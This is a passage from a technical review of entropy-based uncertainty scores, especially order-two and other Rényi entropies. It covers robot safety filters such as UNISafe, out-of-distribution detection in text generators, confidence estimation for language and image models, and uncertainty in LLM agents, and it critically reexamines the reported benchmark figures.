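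Successive steps in a robot's movement are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, so Seo and colleagues treat each recorded run as one data point. For a simulated block-pulling task, they held out 100 runs, took the 95th percentile of the scores in each, and set the threshold at the 96th smallest of these 100 values. A new run under familiar conditions then has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps at or below the threshold. They found that using the highest score in each run instead made the threshold too high to catch unfamiliar situations, because the scores were noisy.

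The guarantee holds for any score, so even random scores would raise false alarms at the promised rate while detecting nothing. It also assumes that the robot behaves as it did in the recorded runs. Yu and colleagues note that the guarantee does not automatically apply when a controller chooses its actions adaptively. A safety filter does this when it overrides the controller's actions.

### A filter that treats unfamiliar situations as failures

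Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, is built around a world model, the network that produces the latent state and predicts how that state will change. Such a model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one example, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a dangerous area, and the model predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe place.

To prevent this, an ensemble of small networks also predicts the next latent state, and UNISafe calculates the order-two score of their predictions. The safety margin at each step is the smaller of a number from a classifier trained to recognise failures and a number proportional to the threshold minus the score. A score above the threshold therefore counts as a failure. UNISafe uses simulated futures to learn the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it behaves as safely as possible from then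 on. If a proposed action would make this margin too low, UNISafe replaces the action with a safer one.

The simplest test was a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data contained no failures, so the filter had to infer the dangerous region from disagreement alone. Seo and colleagues could calculate the correct answer for every state, and they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions of safe and unsafe states classified correctly. The order-two score achieved 0.94, against 0.93 for the variance of the members' means. The proportion of runs that stayed safe was 0.967 against 0.938. They report no spread across training runs for these figures, so the order-two score's lead could be chance.

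Changing the threshold mattered much more than replacing the score with a variance. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter detected only 43% of unsafe states and balanced accuracy fell to 0.71. When they lowered it by 0.3, balanced accuracy was 0.90. With ten members of equal width, the score can reach at most 2.303, so 0.3 is about an eighth of its range.

The benefit of the uncertainty term also depended on the data. In a version with an obstacle, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 careful runs with different numbers of random runs, some of which hit the obstacle.

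| Random runs in the training data | Balanced accuracy without uncertainty | With the order-two score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Once the data included enough failures, the ordinary classifier was sufficient.

In the harder block-pulling task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran the same imperfect controller with different filters from 1,000 starting positions.

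| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 59.3 |
| Failure classifier only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 60.2 |
| Variance of the means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 39.1 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 41.4 |
| Density estimate | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 41.4 |
| Order-two score | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 43.1 |

Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe has the lowest failure rates and model errors, but their table contradicts this. The variance of the means had a lower failure rate, although a gap of two percentage points in 1,000 trials could easily be chance. All three of the other uncertainty scores had lower model errors. The order-two score's advantage over the variance is that the robot left the task unfinished in 8% of trials instead of 28%.

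Seo and colleagues attribute the variance filter's extra caution to its mixing noise with lack of knowledge, but as noted earlier, the variance of the means does not have this problem. The networks used to compute this variance predict only a mean, so they had to be trained differently from those used for the order-two score, and the comparison therefore changes the ensemble as well as the formula. The paper also reports each filter at only one threshold. A looser threshold might have let the variance filter finish more often, but with more failures. A fair comparison would plot failures against unfinished tasks over a range of thresholds for each score.

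Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player removes blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 sequences of commands that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that had only the failure classifier. Because the other filter did not use uncertainty, this large difference supports using some measure of uncertainty but doesn't show that this one is better than others. An extended version of UNISafe also stops the robot if even the replacement action has a score above the threshold. The robot kept working when the target block changed colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training data.

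In the Jenga and block-pulling tasks, the filter evidently caught enough dangerous situations to be useful. This is encouraging because these tasks have 1,024-dimensional latent states, in which tiny differences in width can make the order-two score negative. Seo and colleagues do not report how often that happened, and a score without this flaw might have caught more dangerous situations.

### Networks that share a mistake

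Every disagreement score fails when the ensemble members make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues found a reason this may be common in robots trained only on safe behaviour. Near an obstacle, the recorded drivers always steer away, so the data contain no examples of steering towards it. The world model can then learn to predict much the same next state whatever the steering command, so its prediction for a dangerous command looks like an ordinary, safe one.

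Their ensemble cannot correct this, because its networks learn from the world model's own predictions and so copy its errors. When Yu and colleagues gradually changed the steering commands of recorded examples, the ensemble's score rose on average. They attribute the individual cases in which it fell to shared mistakes, although, as noted earlier, a score passing through zero could cause the same dip. *Biased Dreams* (2026) also examines the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates in models of this type.

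Yu and colleagues also prove conditions under which the filter misses such errors. Let d be the distance between a new command and a familiar one. Suppose that switching to the new command changes the true next state by at least md but changes the model's prediction by at most Ld, where L is smaller than m. If the prediction error for the familiar command is ε, the error for the new one is at least (m − L)d − ε. Suppose also that the warning score for the familiar command is γ below the threshold and rises by at most K for each unit of change in the prediction. The filter then accepts the new command whenever d is at most γ/(KL).

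For example, with m = 1, L = 0.1, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and K = 1, the filter accepts every command up to a distance of 2 from the familiar one. At that distance, the prediction error is at least 1.7, or 17 times the error for the familiar command. The less the model responds to commands, the further from the familiar command the filter can accept dangerous ones. This version of the result covers scores that depend only on the predicted next state. The ensemble's networks also receive the command, which can make the score rise faster and shorten the accepted range.

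Yu and colleagues compared three warning scores on a simulated car that received random steering commands near an obstacle. The first was the distance from the predicted state to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The second came from flow matching, which trains a network to transform familiar predictions into Gaussian noise and treats a poor fit to that noise as a warning. The third was the absolute value of the ensemble's order-two score. If a command's score exceeded the threshold, the filter sampled alternatives and chose the one with the lowest score. The table shows the results of 200 trials for each combination. The "adjusted" world model was trained with an extra term that penalises weak responses to commands.

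| Score | Commands overridden, original model | Safe runs, original model | Safe runs, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 34% | 60% | 80% |
| Flow matching | 31% | 91% | 96% |
| Order-two ensemble score | 46% | 38% | 44% |

The ensemble filter intervened most but kept the car safe least often, so it was often choosing bad replacements. Yu and colleagues attribute this to false agreement among the networks. The absolute value may have contributed, because it leaves some scores near zero even when the networks disagree. The filter searches many alternatives for the lowest score, which makes it more likely to find such a case. Yu and colleagues do not report the signs of the scores, so it is unclear how often this happened.

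Yu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Seo and colleagues, who found that the ensemble score beat density estimates, which are similar in spirit to flow matching. But the experiments differ. Seo and colleagues trained their ensemble on latent states encoded from recorded images, so it could detect errors in the world model. Their filter also looked many steps ahead, while Yu's filter for the car looked only one step ahead. On the block-pulling task, where Yu and colleagues used a filter like UNISafe, the ensemble score did help, reducing failures from 24% without a filter to 20% with the original world model and 15% with the adjusted one.

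The scores were also tested on a real four-legged robot walking around obstacles, with 50 trials for each combination of score and world model. With the original world model, the robot avoided the obstacles in 90% of trials with flow matching and 15% with the ensemble. The adjusted model raised these figures to 100% and 75%. The ensemble's filter planned many steps ahead and the flow-matching filter only one, so the gap between the two does not measure the quality of the scores alone. The ensemble's improvement from 15% to 75% is more informative because the score and the type of filter stayed the same while the world model changed. It suggests that the quality of a disagreement score is limited by the quality of the model whose predictions the ensemble copies.

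### Comparing the two entropies directly

When these studies replaced the order-two score with a variance, a prediction error, a distance or a density estimate, they usually changed something else as well. A result like 0.94 against 0.93 therefore doesn't show whether the Jensen-Shannon divergence would have done better or worse. Gillis and Trappenberg compare three disagreement measures based on Shannon entropy but decline to name the best one for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They argue that the best choice depends on the ensemble and on how the inputs differ from the training data, and that only experiments can settle it.

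Such an experiment would not need many resources for a safety filter. Researchers could reuse the trained ensemble and the recorded runs, calculate both scores for every step, set a conformal threshold for each score, and count how many dangerous steps each one detects. With 10,000 random draws per step, 100 runs of 100 steps would need 100 million draws, which is manageable offline.

Exploration is harder to test because the score determines which data the agent collects, so researchers would have to repeat the whole training process with each score. Estimating the Jensen-Shannon divergence by sampling would be too slow for this, but its Bhattacharyya lower bound needs about as much arithmetic as the order-two score and could replace that score in the same planner.

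## Rényi entropy for the outputs of language and classification models

Most people who use a classifier or a language model have only one model, so they cannot measure disagreement between models. They can still measure how spread out its prediction is and use that to guess whether its answer is wrong. This spread mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Researchers usually judge such an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones has an AUROC of 1.

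### The highest probability and matching draws

A classifier's confidence score is usually the probability of its top answer. Rényi entropy of order infinity is minus the logarithm of that probability, so the two rank predictions identically. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, no other order detects wrong answers better, because the chance that the top answer is wrong is one minus its probability. Another order can help only if the probabilities are inaccurate or the user wants to know something else, such as whether the input is unfamiliar.

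With two classes, every Rényi order above zero ranks predictions the same way, because the entropy always rises as a prediction approaches 50/50. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, a prediction that splits its probability evenly between two answers has the same entropy at order infinity as one that gives 0.5 to one answer and 0.05 to each of ten others. At order two, their entropies are 0.693 and 1.291 nats, and at order one they are 0.693 and 1.844 nats.

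Rényi entropy of order two depends on the chance that two independent draws match, which users can estimate without seeing the model's probabilities. If a language model answers a question five times, and three answers agree and the other two match nothing, then 3 of the 10 possible pairs match. On average, this fraction equals the sum of squared probabilities, even with very few samples. No estimate of Shannon entropy has this property. The usual estimate from five answers cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.609 nats, even if the model has thousands of possible answers.

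*p-less Sampling* (2025) uses the same quantity to choose a language model's next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the chance that two draws match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this cutoff is 0.54, so only the top token is kept. For 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 0.345, so the top two are kept. The top token is always kept, because the sum of squares cannot exceed the largest probability.

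### Unfamiliar inputs to text generators

In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) tried to detect unusual inputs, such as a Catalan sentence given to a system that translates from Spanish, using only the probabilities of the output tokens. One of their scores is the Rényi divergence of each next-token prediction from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, averaged over the sentence. This divergence equals a constant minus the prediction's Rényi entropy. Another score is the smallest divergence between the sentence's average prediction and stored averages from training sentences.

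They tested the scores on inputs in related languages, on technical text, and on conversations unlike those a chatbot had trained on. The table compares the scores' AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs with that of two baselines. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal state is from its states on training data, so computing it requires access to those states.

| Score | Language | Technical domain | Dialogue |
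|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Divergence from nearest training sentence | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Highest probability | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The published rule for the first score raises an alarm when predictions are confident, meaning far from uniform, although Darrin and colleagues also describe the score as average uncertainty. Confidence could be a warning sign. In one of their examples, the system copied a Catalan sentence instead of translating it.

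They also measured how filtering affected translation quality, using BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. They set each threshold so that about 80% of familiar sentences passed. Among unfamiliar sentences, filtering by divergence from uniform raised the average BLEU of those that remained from 30.8 to 39.9. Filtering by highest probability lowered the average to 26.7, which means it removed sentences the system translated well.

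For the nearest-sentence score, orders close to zero worked best on dialogue. Darrin and colleagues conclude that the tail of unlikely tokens contains useful information, but the gain might instead come from a change in the direction of the divergence. As α approaches zero, D_α(P‖Q) approaches α times the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(Q‖P), provided both distributions give every token some probability. In their score, P is the training sentence and Q is the new one. An order near zero therefore ranks inputs by D(Q‖P) rather than D(P‖Q), and D(Q‖P) is large when the new sentence's likely tokens were improbable in training. Testing order one in both directions would help to distinguish these explanations.

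On BLOOMZ, a general-purpose language model for which German was the unfamiliar language, divergence from uniform no longer outperformed the highest probability, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.59. The nearest-sentence score reached 0.71, against 0.66 for the Mahalanobis distance.

Later work has applied the same family of scores to detecting AI-generated text. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) averages Rényi entropy over the positions where a text contains an unlikely token. The paper's argument is that entropy is more stable than log-probability under small edits to the text. If an edit multiplies a rare token's probability by some factor, the log-probability shifts by the logarithm of that factor, however rare the token is. The entropy of the whole prediction shifts by an amount that shrinks with the token's probability p, roughly as p^α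 at orders α below one and as p at orders above one. For a token with probability 0.0001, the shift is roughly 0.01 at order 1/2 and 0.0001 at order two. The low orders that respond most to the tail are therefore also the least stable.

### Whole answers, one order at a time

Averaging the entropy of each token does not give the entropy of a whole answer. Shannon's two-step rule gives the entropy of the whole answer at order one, but it fails at other orders. In the earlier example with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the rule gave 0.987 nats at order two, while the correct value is 0.944.

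*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the rule that does hold. It weights each partial answer by its probability raised to the power β, with the weights rescaled to sum to one. It then averages exp((1−β)h), where h is the order-β entropy of the next step, takes the logarithm and divides by 1−β. In the example, the first step is a fair coin flip worth 0.693 nats, and its two results get equal weight. One leaves nothing to decide and contributes 1. The other leaves a choice between 2/3 and 1/3 and contributes 5/9. The average is 7/9, so the second step adds −ln(7/9) = 0.251 nats, for a total of 0.944.

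A language model can write too many different answers to sum over them all, so the Rényi entropy is estimated using power sampling, which some people already use to improve answers. Power sampling draws answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the model's probability for an answer, and so favours likely answers. It extends several partial answers, called particles, in parallel and occasionally replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. The weights used for this also give an estimate of the sum of p^α over all answers, from which the Rényi entropy of order α can be calculated. At α = 4, the entropy estimate falls more than one nat below the true value in at most 5% of runs, for any number of particles.

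The next-token probabilities from the same run also give a score at any other order, which is the sum of the Rényi entropies at each token. Near order zero, this score is a multiple of the answer's length. At an order β above one, each entropy is at least the negative log-probability of the most likely token and at most β/(β−1) times that value, a factor of 2 at order two and 4/3 at order four. High-order scores therefore behave much like the answer's log-probability.

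The exponential of the Rényi entropy of order 1/2, exp(H_½), is the smallest expected number of random draws needed to match a token sampled from a model's distribution p. If the draws are made independently from a distribution q, matching token y takes 1/q(y) draws on average, so the expected number is Σ p(y)/q(y). This is smallest when q is proportional to √p(y), where it equals (Σ√p(y))² = exp(H_½). For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the minimum is 2.56 draws, compared with 3 when q = p.

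Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested these scores on 500 mathematics problems from each of two sets, MATH500 and the easier GSM8K. They used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and set the number of particles to 32 and α to 4. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct, averaged over the four models.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/2 | 0.851 | 0.740 |
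| Order 1 | 0.834 | 0.740 |
| Order 4 | 0.824 | 0.717 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.584 | 0.734 |
| Answer length | 0.736 | 0.548 |

Among scores that need no extra sampling, Rényi entropy of order 1/2 was the best in 10 of 13 settings (these and five others). On MATH500, it beat log-probability by 0.022 to 0.044 for every model. When one 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer the 20% of problems with the highest order-1/2 scores, its accuracy on the remaining problems was 86.0%, up from 75.8%.

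Answer length complicates the result, because wrong answers to MATH500 tend to be longer and lowering the order moves the score towards a measure of length. For one model, length alone reached 0.852, compared with 0.884 for order 1/2. Length does not explain the whole lead over log-probability, which persisted among answers of similar length. But on GSM8K, where length is a weak predictor of correctness, orders 1/2 and 1 tie on average, so the lower order has a clear advantage over Shannon entropy only on MATH500. The particles also come from the sharpened distribution at every order, so the order-1/2 score is not quite the order-1/2 entropy of the model's own answers.

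The order-four score, which takes no extra computation, was useful for deciding where to use more computing time. One model was run on MATH500 with 8 particles, and the problems were divided into thirds by score and rerun with 64. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points in the most certain third and rose by 3.0 and 5.4 points in the other two. Rerunning only the uncertain problems matched the accuracy of using 64 particles on every problem, with 34.2% fewer particles.

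### Distributions over meanings

An entropy over wordings counts answers as different even when they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, an established remedy, samples several answers, uses a second model to group those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. This procedure is slow. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses Rényi entropy in the same role and adds a penalty for uncertainty in the answers' probabilities. It reports better detection of false answers in tests on fairly small models.

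Semantic Self-Distillation, a method from Phillips and colleagues, estimates uncertainty without sampling answers when the system is in use. For each of 4,000 training questions, they drew 32 answers from a language model, used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and compressed the vectors to 16 dimensions. They then trained a small network to predict the distribution of these vectors, as a mixture of Gaussians, from the language model's internal state at the end of the question, before it had written anything. The uncertainty score is the order-two Rényi entropy of that mixture.

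They tested the score on 1,000 held-out questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MMLU, which covers academic subjects and needs more reasoning. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC for predicting wrong answers, averaged over seven language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Score | Needed for each new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
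|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | many answers, compared in pairs | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of sampled answer vectors | many answers | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Classifier trained on correctness labels | one pass | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Classifier trained on semantic entropy | one pass | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Order-two entropy of the predicted mixture | one pass | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The predicted mixture did about as well as the sampled vectors it learned from, but worse than simpler classifiers that also need only one pass. But it can also score a particular answer. The probability density it gives an answer separated the language model's own answers from answers to other questions with an AUROC above 0.95 for most models, but was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62. Performance varied between language models, depending largely on how well the small network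 reproduced the spread of the sampled answers.

In 16 dimensions, order-two entropy can also make a question look much safer than it is. Suppose 90% of the answers fall in a wide cluster and 10% in a separate cluster half as wide in every dimension. Before weighting, the narrow cluster's peak density is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times that of the wide one, so it dominates the integral of the squared density even after its weight of 0.1 is squared. The order-two entropy is 6.49 nats lower than if all the answers were in the wide cluster, while the Shannon entropy is only 0.78 nats lower.

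### Separating the question from the image

*COMET* (Chun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi entropy of order two for models that answer questions about images, and separates uncertainty caused by a broad question from uncertainty caused by an unclear image. For example, "What is in this picture?" has many possible answers before anyone sees the picture, whereas a yes-or-no question has two.

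Suppose a question has K equally likely candidate answers, and s(y) is the probability that answer y fits the image. The distribution over fitting answers is π(y) = s(y)/(K Z₁), where Z₁ is the average of s(y) over the candidates. If Z₂ is the average of s(y)², the sum of π(y)² is Z₂/(K Z₁²), so

H₂(π) = ln K + (2 ln Z₁ − ln Z₂).

The term ln K depends only on the question. The term in brackets is zero if every candidate fits the image equally well, and negative otherwise. For example, if someone asks whether a car is blue, dark blue or red, and the photo fits both blues, then ln K is 1.099, Z₁ and Z₂ are both 2/3, and the bracket is −0.405. The total is 0.693, or ln 2, as expected when two answers remain.

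To train the system, Chun and colleagues collected 200,000 pairs of images and questions, with 32 candidate answers for each pair taken from similar questions in an existing dataset. A model scored how well each candidate fitted. They then trained small networks attached to the image model to predict the two terms from the image and question alone, so the finished system does not need to generate an answer. Finally, they adjusted the networks on about 11,000 examples labelled by whether the image model had answered correctly.

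The evaluation covered four image models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. On open-ended questions, COMET's average AUROC was between 0.734 and 0.799, depending on the model. The best alternative, asking the model whether its own answer was correct, scored between 0.667 and 0.714. COMET also had the best average at detecting unanswerable questions and hallucinations. On multiple-choice questions, it led for three of the four models.

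For one of the models, they report the average AUROC over eight benchmarks for several ways of training the same networks:

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| COMET without the labelled examples | 0.592 |
| Labelled examples only | 0.772 to 0.775 |
| Shannon entropy as a single target, then labelled examples | 0.729 |
| Order-two entropy as a single target, then labelled examples | 0.735 |
| COMET with its two terms, then labelled examples | 0.798 |

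Most of COMET's performance comes from the labelled examples, and its two-term training adds about 0.025. In the direct comparison between the two rows with a single entropy target, order two leads Shannon entropy by only 0.006. Order two was better on five of the eight benchmarks, but Shannon entropy was clearly better at detecting hallucinations, at 0.626 against 0.538. Such a small and inconsistent difference is weak evidence for either order.

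### Testing the argument about the tail

Chun and colleagues justify using order two by the contrast seen earlier, in the prediction that gives one answer a probability of 0.9. If the probabilities of a core of plausible answers stay the same while the remaining probability spreads over an ever longer tail, Shannon entropy grows without limit but order-two entropy stays bounded.

Rényi entropy of order two barely depends on how many unlikely answers are in the tail. This is an advantage if the tail consists of misspellings and odd phrasings of the main answer, since their number is noise. But if the tail consists of other drugs that a photographed pill might be, their number matters because a pharmacist has to rule them out.

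The experiments on mathematics problems support the same conclusion. The best order there was 1/2, which gives the tail more weight than Shannon entropy does, so the unlikely tokens evidently carried some useful information. The COMET experiments cannot settle the question, because their lists of 32 candidates limit Shannon entropy to ln 32, or 3.466 nats, and keep the tail from growing without limit.

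The second part of their argument is that differential Shannon entropy depends on how answers are represented as points in a continuous space. This is true, but it is also true of order-two entropy. The bound on the order-two entropy with a 10% tail is 0.211 nats only if the core is one unit wide. If a different representation makes the core 100 units wide, the bound becomes 4.816 nats. Rescaling everything by the same factor shifts all scores equally, so their ranking stays the same, but a representation that stretches some regions more than others can reorder them.

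COMET mostly avoids this problem because its bracketed term is minus the order-two Rényi divergence of the fitting answers from the candidates, and divergences do not depend on the representation. Kullback-Leibler divergence, the order-one case, has the same property, and with a finite list of K candidates the Shannon entropy also splits into two terms, ln K minus that divergence. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate version of this split. The benefit they found from predicting two terms instead of one might therefore also exist at order one.

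### Agents that act over many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents that call software tools and exchange messages with users over many steps. In the survey *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues suggest that Rényi entropy, Tsallis entropy and informational energy (the sum of squared probabilities) may be worth investigating for agents, but they did not test any of them. Their pilot study used simulated customer-service tasks and measured the likelihood of the agent's output, its token entropy, and the confidence it stated when asked. These standard scores predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.69.

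Changing the order would also disturb their framework, which uses Shannon's two-step rule to treat the uncertainty of a whole task as a sum of terms for the initial request, each action, and each reply from a user or tool. A Rényi version would need the modified rule, which reweights every possible history by a power of its probability. The contributions of actions and replies would then no longer add up, and the reweighting would require the probabilities of a user's replies, which the agent's developer usually does not know.

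Oh and colleagues add that token probabilities are not consistently available for most leading commercial models, so none of these entropies can be calculated directly. Counting matching answers across several runs of the agent would still give an estimate of the order-two entropy, but they consider repeated runs too expensive for long tasks.
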